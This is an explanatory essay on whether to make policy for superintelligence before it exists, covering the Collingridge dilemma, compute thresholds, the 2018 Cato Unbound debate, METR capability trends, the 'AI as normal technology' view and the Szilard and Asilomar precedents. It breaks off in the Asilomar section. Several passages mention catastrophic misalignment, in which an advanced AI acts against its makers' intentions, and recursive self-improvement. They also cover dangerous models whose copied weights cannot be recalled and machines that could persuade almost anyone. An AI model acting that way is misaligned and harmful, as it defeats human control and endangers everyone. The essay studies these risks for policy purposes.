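# Making policy for the Singularity before the technology exists, and the case for setting standards early

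## What acting before the technology exists means

The Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for anyone to foresee or control. Making policy for it means deciding what governments, companies and engineers should do about such machines before anyone has built them. People have disagreed for decades about whether this is worth trying. Some hold that rules written before anyone understands the technology will be useless or harmful. Others reply that by the time everyone understands it, its builders and users will have settled most of the important questions.

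The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge largely popularized the name "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same word decades earlier, apparently to describe ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered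 superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, because past that point "our models must be discarded".

The singularity hypothesis, as the philosopher David Thorstad describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, requires machine intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it produces a break in human history. Thorstad thinks this unlikely, partly because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only a huge increase in labour and capital kept chips improving on schedule.

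Policy can also start from a weaker idea, transformative AI, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, he wrote that he wanted something more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people across most kinds of work). Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whereas superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Readers often miss how high the bar for "transformative" is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Current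 policy deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Why superintelligence is an unusual policy problem

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what would be different about governing superintelligence. They don't argue that it will come, and they avoid choosing a political philosophy. For example, someone who gives economic equality a weight X today may have reason to give it a different weight, f(X), under special circumstances Y. The useful cases are those where the circumstances push people with quite different politics in the same direction. The result is a "vector field", which gives a direction of change from each starting point rather than a single policy.

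Everyone alive would share the danger of a failed transition to superintelligence, including people who have never heard of AI, so fairness gives them a claim on the benefits. Wealth and power might concentrate in a few hands, or pass to people who hold little of either now. The gains might also be enormous. If the world economy grew fifty to seventy-five times larger, 5% of its output would pay every person $40,000 a year, and whether the rich shared at all would matter much more than how much they shared. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence first, so most parties would do well to agree on sharing now, before a likely winner emerges and agreement becomes harder.

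Other circumstances concern how government itself works. Developers racing each other may skimp on safety, and a superintelligent machine might discover weapons so cheap that only extreme international cooperation could contain them. Digital minds that can copy themselves might deserve moral consideration, and if they could vote, they could outnumber all other voters. Familiar principles could also fail. Consent makes many dealings legitimate, but it would mean little if a machine could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Policymakers would need technical understanding to rethink such matters from first principles, and they would have to do it while events moved unusually fast. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that governments would need to be able either to decide very quickly or to slow the technology down.

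### Four ideas about timing

Much of the dispute is about a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, in *The Social Control of Technology*. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to steer while nobody knows its effects, but hard to steer by the time people do. In Edwardian Britain, for example, the loudest complaint about cars was dust. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* named it the chief cause of feeling against cars, and in 1908 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would legislate against it (Hansard). Exhaust fumes became a serious public concern much later, when whole economies ran on petrol. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that millions of dirty cars are usually on the road before the cleanup starts, and that everyone with an interest in leaving things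 alone then resists it.

The dilemma's implications for policy are less clear than its popularity suggests. Thierer, a free-market critic of early regulation, reads it as an implicit call to control new technologies while they are young in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018). Collingridge's own remedies were subtler and did not require anyone to predict the harm. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, they included keeping several technical options open, making mistakes less damaging, and preferring technologies that society can correct later.

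The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law can follow. Chesterman (2026) gives an example in *Architecture Without an Architect*. Traffic law in many places makes it an offence to leave a car unattended, which was sensible until cars began to drive themselves. Legislators now have to amend a rule that nobody meant to apply to driverless vehicles.

Path dependence means that early choices persist because later users, products and institutions build on them. For example, countries settled on different wall sockets long ago, and builders installed them in houses while manufacturers made plugs to fit. Travellers still carry adapters because replacing every socket in a country would be too expensive to justify the convenience.

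Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A family that rents for a year in a new town before buying a house pays rent partly to keep that choice open. Suppose a machine costs 100 and will prove to be worth either 90 or 110, with equal odds. Buying now gains nothing on average. A buyer who can wait to learn the value gains 10 half the time and otherwise declines, for an average gain of 5 before subtracting the cost of delay. If the possible values are 50 and 150, buying now still gains nothing on average, but the average gain from waiting rises to 25. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, derives a result of this kind for firms adopting AI and adds a third option, a small trial, which beats waiting exactly when the expected value of the capability it builds exceeds the trial's cost.

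Advocates of waiting and advocates of acting early can both appeal to option value. A government keeps a choice open by declining to legislate, but it may also have to act now so that it can still legislate later.

### Five kinds of early action

"Acting early" covers several quite different things, and a person may sensibly favour some of them and oppose the rest.

Research and forecasting are the least expensive ways to act early, and they commit nobody to a policy. A government can discard a bad forecast with little loss. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend treating forecasts as military planners treat contingencies, by preparing for what is plausible and serious without waiting to agree on how likely it is. They also want governments to name in advance the events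 that would make them reconsider, such as an AI system finishing a multiweek software project on its own.

Building state capacity means hiring people who understand the technology and giving them the means to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do some of this work. The salaries and laboratories are expensive. A minister can close such an office quickly, but reassembling its staff would take years. One school of thought holds that governments should build this capacity before writing any rules.

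An informal standard is a shared technical rule that spreads because people adopt it, with no law or official body requiring it. A formal standard goes through the official procedure of a recognised standards body. Informal standards need no statute and little public money, but path dependence can make them a bigger intervention than they appear. Once enough products rely on a standard, no single authority can withdraw it, so a cheap early decision may outlast an expensive one.

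A transparency law requires developers to disclose their safety practices and incidents without dictating how they build models. The burden on companies is mostly paperwork and some loss of secrecy. A legislature can repeal the law later, though information already published will remain public.

Binding limits are the kind of early policy with the greatest downsides. They often apply above a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a strict version in which states would prohibit training runs above the threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let rival states verify all of it. Parliament can repeal a limit, but repeal does not bring back the companies that moved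 abroad or the years of lost research.

### The arguments for waiting

Nobody knows what form the technology will take. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and machines, and improved human biology. A law aimed at one would miss the others. Narrower rules have the same problem. Compute thresholds rely on dangerous models needing enormous training runs, and Barnett, who favours thresholds, grants that a far more efficient method could make them obsolete. A 2018 debate in the online journal Cato Unbound centred on the claim that this uncertainty made policy premature.

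The technology's arrival date is as uncertain as its design. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. They add that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. Policymakers who prepare for the wrong decade may waste money and political patience, and leave behind rules that don't fit the technology when it arrives.

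Bad rules also do damage. Chesterman blames a 2001 moratorium for the United States falling behind in stem-cell research, and cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy at an early stage, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025). On this view, the harm from a premature rule is largely invisible because it consists of things people never build.

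Even a good rule may not bind anyone. Vinge thought the military and economic advantages of automation were so compelling that a prohibition "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Companies can also move to more permissive countries. Thierer is more moderate. He expects law to keep some influence over technology but rarely to catch up with it, and he thinks this is why governments are turning from statutes to softer tools.

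### The arguments for acting

Bostrom and colleagues observe that countries typically need "years or decades" to develop and adopt well-considered international norms and policies. If the technology arrives sooner, a government that waited for certainty will have nothing ready. It may then legislate in a panic, which produces many of the bad rules that opponents of early standards worry about.

Governments will lose some policy options if they wait. Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so governments could still find and monitor them. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make this harder and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is progress in training methods. Estimates of how fast it cuts the computation needed for a given level of AI capability run from threefold to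 sixtyfold a year. After three years, a developer would need one twenty-seventh of the original computation at the lower rate and about one part in 216,000 at the higher rate. A regulatory threshold set at the original amount of computation would by then catch very few systems of that capability.

Early choices also persist whether or not a government makes them. If a government stays out, the engineers and companies building the technology at the time will choose the interfaces and form the habits that later products depend on. Vinge was pessimistic about prohibition but wrote that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push may be hard to identify.

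The last argument for acting early is that some harm can't be undone. Regulators eventually caught up with car exhaust, but the UCLA article points out that catching up counts as success only where the damage is slow and reversible. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities after their mothers took thalidomide, and the United States tightened its law on drug trials in response. The possible harms of superintelligence include human extinction, which would leave nobody to correct the law. A lesser disaster might be just as hard to reverse. The trained weights of a leading open model, the numbers that make it work, fill about one terabyte, so anyone who has them can copy them onto an ordinary disk. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

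## The 2018 Cato Unbound debate and the case for waiting

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Many critics dismissed this as a publicity stunt. The online journal Cato Unbound used the occasion to ask whether governments should begin making law and policy for machines as intelligent as people before anyone had built one. Five writers debated the question in April and May 2018, and some of their claims were specific enough to check against later events.

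### Five positions on planning for general AI

Roland Benedikter, a professor at the Eurac Research institute in Bolzano, wanted governments to act at once. He accepted that true AI was unlikely before mid-century, but he thought Saudi Arabia had set a precedent that democracies would have to answer. He asked states and the United Nations to clarify the legal status of intelligent robots, and pointed to a 2017 European Parliament resolution that suggested "electronic personhood" for the most advanced robots and a compulsory register of them. In a later, more cautious reply, he explained that Mady Delvaux, the member behind the resolution, was mainly concerned with who would be liable for a robot's actions. He said she wanted lawmakers to keep discussing the question without yet deciding anything they might be unable to reverse.

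Zoltan Istvan, a former US presidential candidate, is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to outgrow their biological limits through technology. He agreed with Benedikter about setting up task forces and national bodies, and had already delivered a bill of rights for intelligent machines and cyborgs to the US Capitol. But he opposed any limit on research that was not explicitly hurting people. He also saw a difficulty with his own programme, which was that the laws written for Sophia would be nearly obsolete by the time she was as clever as a person, because a year later she might be many times cleverer.

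Rachel Lomasky, a machine-learning researcher, thought it was far too soon to make policy for the Singularity. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robot law at the University of Washington, thought doing so would distract from the machines that already existed. He illustrated a problem with robot rights by imagining an AI that claims both the right to procreate and the right to vote, copies itself instantly, and demands a vote for every copy.

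David Friedman of the Santa Clara University School of Law raised the same puzzle about copies. He asked what would happen if a program rented ten thousand computers just before an election. He proposed no policy. On timing, he mainly attacked long-range forecasts, including the forecast that general AI was a long way off.

### Lomasky's premises and what became of them

Lomasky made the fullest case for waiting in her reply, Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*. She expected general AI someday, but thought it was too far away for anyone to predict what form it would take, let alone how it would affect government. She argued that legislators would not understand it either, since they had just questioned Mark Zuckerberg and misunderstood the basics of how Facebook makes money. She also expected politicians to exploit citizens' apprehension about new technology. For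 these reasons, she thought regulation would resemble a "bull in a china shop" and planning for general AI was futile.

She did want some action on existing software. Her first essay called for people to check training data for bias and to decide how much transparency to require of programs that make important decisions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a slightly earlier article in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar distinction. It treats the Singularity as too speculative to justify controls on AI in general, because these would sacrifice benefits such as better cancer detection, but it supports a pause on autonomous weapons.

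Lomasky's case for waiting depends on two claims, that waiting does no harm and that acting now is dangerous. She supports the first with the premise that general AI is far away, and the second with the premises that its form is unknown, legislators are ignorant and the public is afraid.

She thought general AI was distant for technical reasons. A human player could adapt within minutes to a chess variant where the aim is to lose the king, but a chess program of 2018 could not. A Google network had needed 16,000 processors to learn to identify cat videos, and still got fewer than 75% right. She doubted that backpropagation, the method by which a neural network adjusts its internal numbers after each error, would ever produce general intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, thought the field would have to start again. But developers still train frontier models with backpropagation,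 and a single model can now translate, write software and pass a bar exam.

The evaluation nonprofit METR has tried to measure this progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, then find a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

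People disagree about how far this applies to ordinary work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. METR also set some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, but rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with clearly below it a year earlier.

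*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both measures grew at METR's pace, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. Naam thinks the lag is getting longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

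Errors in METR's own measurements seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. At that pace, an error of 2.3 times changes the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

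Some of the people building the technology now expect it very soon. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that his co-founder puts the chance of "Minimal AGI", as the name suggests a less demanding standard, at over 50% before 2028, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Both men have a professional stake in AI, and confident predictions of its arrival have failed since I. J. Good's day. But Lomasky's case for waiting depended on general AI being so remote that delay would do no harm, and nobody can now promise that it is so remote. Even Naam's figures suggest only a lag behind the benchmarks, which is a much weaker claim than Lomasky's.

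Her claim that nobody knew what form AI would take has held up far better, and the debate is good evidence for it. The participants wondered whether a robot might marry, vote or make a pilgrimage to Mecca. Language models came next, and they run in data centres and have no bodies. A compulsory register of smart robots would not have covered ChatGPT. Friedman and Calo did both foresee that copying would cause trouble, and it is now a central problem for anyone who wants to recall a dangerous model. A policy based on the ease of copying would have aged better than one based on robots.

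Lomasky was also right that many legislators understand little about technology, but the results have been less uniform than she expected. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor credit American officials with foresight over self-driving cars. Regulators set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke licences. When Cruise lost its licence, it fell behind Waymo, which had a better safety record. Regulators moved slowly on social media, partly because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Waiting does not teach legislators about technology, so their ignorance is a better reason to hire experts than to do nothing.

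Fear does drive politics. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety worries have taken over public discussion of AI at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. But this weakens the case for waiting, because a legislature that puts the subject off is more likely to take it up in a panic. Scares also don't always produce bad law. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, US markets added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

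If we cannot be sure that the Singularity is far off, Lomasky's other premises still count against detailed statutes about machines nobody has seen, but they do not show that it is too early for any policy.

### Calo and the harms of the present

Calo argued that governments should spend their limited attention on robots and algorithms already in use. Robots on the roads and in the air had already begun to kill people, and algorithms increasingly affected people's lives and liberty. He put machines that could match the whole range of human thought "somewhere between a century and infinity away". In a footnote, he compared disagreement about this timeline to disagreement about climate change, and quoted an expert who thought robots were about as smart as insects.

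A century from 2018 is 2118, about ninety years later than Hassabis now expects. Calo could still be right about the date, because nobody has yet shown a machine with every human cognitive ability. His appeal to an overwhelming consensus is harder to defend, because the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047.

His point about present harms did not depend on a date. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch a case the doctor has missed.

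The more doubtful premise is that attention to future AI comes at the expense of people whom AI harms today. Sinha holds a version of this view and argues that grand language about AI misdirects public concern. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that talk of a "runaway" model shifts responsibility from the company to its product. The language can be loose, as when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". His remark prompted a rebuttal, Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026).

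Yet many policies serve both concerns. A duty to report accidents would help patients failed by faulty hospital tools and governments watching for signs of something worse. The two concerns sometimes conflict. Publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely and helps defenders, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. To decide whether to publish on Calo's grounds, a government would have to know that the more dangerous systems are far off.

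### Why uncertain timing cuts both ways

Friedman agreed that human-level AI was unlikely within a decade or two, but he thought Calo's confidence was unjustified. In his Cato Unbound reply, he recalled that experts had thought a program that could beat a human champion at Go was at least five to ten years away, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one. He argued that human-level AI needs both a powerful enough computer and the right program. Hardware progress is roughly predictable, but a new programming idea may come suddenly. General AI could arrive "next week. Or next century. Or never." He added that only one country needs to allow it.

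This uncertainty is bad for detailed rules. Suppose a bill takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon will grow about a hundredfold in that time, so any clause that describes what models can do will probably be out of date before it applies. Istvan had the same worry about his laws for Sophia.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to delay, since a legislature that waits two years to start will face models with horizons a hundred times as long. Waiting is safe only if a clear warning comes early enough to act on, so a government that needs five years to prepare good rules needs at least five years' warning. Experts still thought a computer victory over top Go players was years away when it happened. Evidence of a danger may also appear only when the danger does, a dilemma California's lawmakers later faced.

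People who favour waiting often cite the poor record of AI forecasts, but that record is also a reason to doubt forecasts that general AI is distant. A government that gives up on predicting the date has no reason to write precise rules for 2045 or to think that 2045 is when it will need them.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a case for restraint that, unlike earlier versions, doesn't depend on advanced AI being far off. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute how quickly those capabilities change the world. They use "normal" to describe technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them.

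They separate four things that people often confuse: inventing a new AI method, building useful products with it, a person or firm deciding to use those products, and their spread through society. Each has its own limits on how fast it can happen. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines and change how people worked. According to a study they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

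If this is right, slow diffusion gives governments the warning that forecasters can't. Even if a laboratory built something astonishing, society would still have years to see its effects and respond.

They base their policy on how little anyone knows. They reject attempts to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to reason from. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, then resolved the question by taking more measurements. They therefore want governments to pay for better evidence and to prefer policies that do little harm if the assumptions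 behind them are wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Many of the measures are uncontroversial, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting accidents and hiring technical experts into government. Others, such as releasing open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but would make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

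They firmly oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that licences and bans on open models would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Such policies would also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could be exploited in all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

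Narayanan and Kapoor still want people to identify ethical problems as early as possible and to develop norms and standards that shape how companies deploy AI. They would mainly hold off on drastic controls, which would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

### Replies and revisions

The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, and sees no reason why it won't. A company could pay people to record themselves doing almost any job, including managing other AIs, then add the recordings to the next round of training. The argument about diffusion relies on the slowness of people and organisations, but a new firm staffed by machines would have few old habits to change.

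The most serious challenge comes from AI companies, which adopt their own products faster than any hospital could. If AI speeds up AI research, each model helps to build the next, and capabilities could jump before the rest of the economy has adopted the last generation of models. This is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure it at Anthropic. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement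 less than a year away.

Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this. They wrote in 2025 that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and that a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden break. They also argued that benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy AI, so faster progress in the lab matters less than it seems. This answer is weaker for a system that could do damage before its release. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where a government may have strong reasons to deploy quickly and in secret.

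Other critics think they concede too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects to the label itself and treats the word "normal" as rhetoric.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan made a larger change in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He urged his audience to take that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

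In November the two authors and a colleague founded a research organisation to study the obstacles between AI's capabilities and its effects. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and they list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. The 2025 essay had said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. Institutional reform is compatible with that claim, but it is more urgent than the word "normal" suggests.

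The revised view gives governments something specific to watch for, but much of the evidence is inside a few companies, where outsiders can see only part of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

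## Szilard, Asilomar and the record of preparing early

The usual example of someone preparing for a technology before it existed is Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the first atomic bomb, and tried to keep it from the Nazis. Another example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for a new kind of genetic engineering. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, have looked closely at both cases and searched history for more.

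### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. He had just read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called talk of industrial atomic energy "moonshine". Neutrons carry no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

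Szilard didn't know which element might sustain a chain reaction, and nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein works through an example from the patent Szilard applied for in 1934. Carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and releases one neutron, which hits beryllium and frees another pair. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the chain never grows. Wellerstein concludes that the patent didn't describe a bomb, or really even a reactor, and that physicists of the time had good reason to dismiss it.

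Szilard still took the military danger seriously, having read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. He wanted to keep the patent secret, which British law allowed only if he assigned it to the government. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). Wellerstein thinks secrecy was not the main purpose, and told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard hoped officials would take an interest and pay for experiments. Grace studied the episode for MIRI and could not settle which he wanted. According to MIRI's summary of her findings in *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

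By December 1938 Szilard had given up on making the process work, so he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he learned that chemists in Germany had split uranium, and he cancelled the request by telegram. The main benefit of his five years of worry was that he knew immediately to find out whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons.

### Who refused to keep quiet

By then Szilard was in New York, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. When Szilard proposed keeping fission research secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that a 10% chance was hardly remote if it meant they might die. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming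 the worst and taking precautions. People who disagree about early AI policy often differ in the same way.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the head of the main French group, that he might soon cable a proposal to stop publishing. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened next. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi sent Joliot a letter that did not mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea and published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi had agreed to hold back their papers only because the majority wanted it. Once the French had published, he saw no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial number. He argued that if the Americans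 stayed silent, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results while withholding their own.

Szilard's friends then proposed a workable scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr doubted that important results could stay secret but went along with the plan. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the group brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

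Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only known backers were two refugees. If his team published late, it might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power, which he thought would come much sooner than a bomb. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had announced his result. His refusal was enough to end the pact, because the other laboratories had little reason to stay silent while a rival published. His team published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) on 22 April. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, alerted their governments, and official research began.

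### The secrets that held

Szilard kept trying. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists extra, since they would be giving up publications they needed for their careers. The government committee he approached left the matter to the scientists.

The most valuable secret was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but George Pegram, the head of the department, took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Louis Turner of Princeton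 also delayed a paper that in effect explained how to make plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen any connection with fission, published the first step towards plutonium. Their colleagues protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send him all papers on fission before publication, and within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, without any government involvement. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

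Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace, more cautiously, judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, across the ways things might have gone, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Szilard is better known for the 1939 letter in which he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Wellerstein doubts that the letter affected when the bomb was built. It led to a small committee, but the full American programme began only after British scientists showed in 1941 that a bomb was practical. Byers, in *Fermi and Szilard*, also dates the bomb project to when the British findings arrived. Joliot's paper had helped to start the British research, so a successful embargo in 1939 might have delayed the Allied bomb too.

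Szilard's story is therefore a weaker example of early action than it first appears. He persuaded almost nobody in the years when he was far ahead of everyone. He predicted this in 1935, when he complained that action would seem "premature" to most people until it was too late. His colleagues accepted secrecy in 1940, when fission was an established fact and German troops were overrunning France. But the secrecy lasted much longer than they intended, an example of path dependence. Wellerstein traces its gradual change from the physicists' self-censorship to the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and says that even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war.

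### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The biologists at Asilomar were worried about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford lectured on this work at a summer school in Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty people there debating the hazards of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. In 1972 Berg's group joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, but Berg decided not to after another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him it was extremely dangerous.

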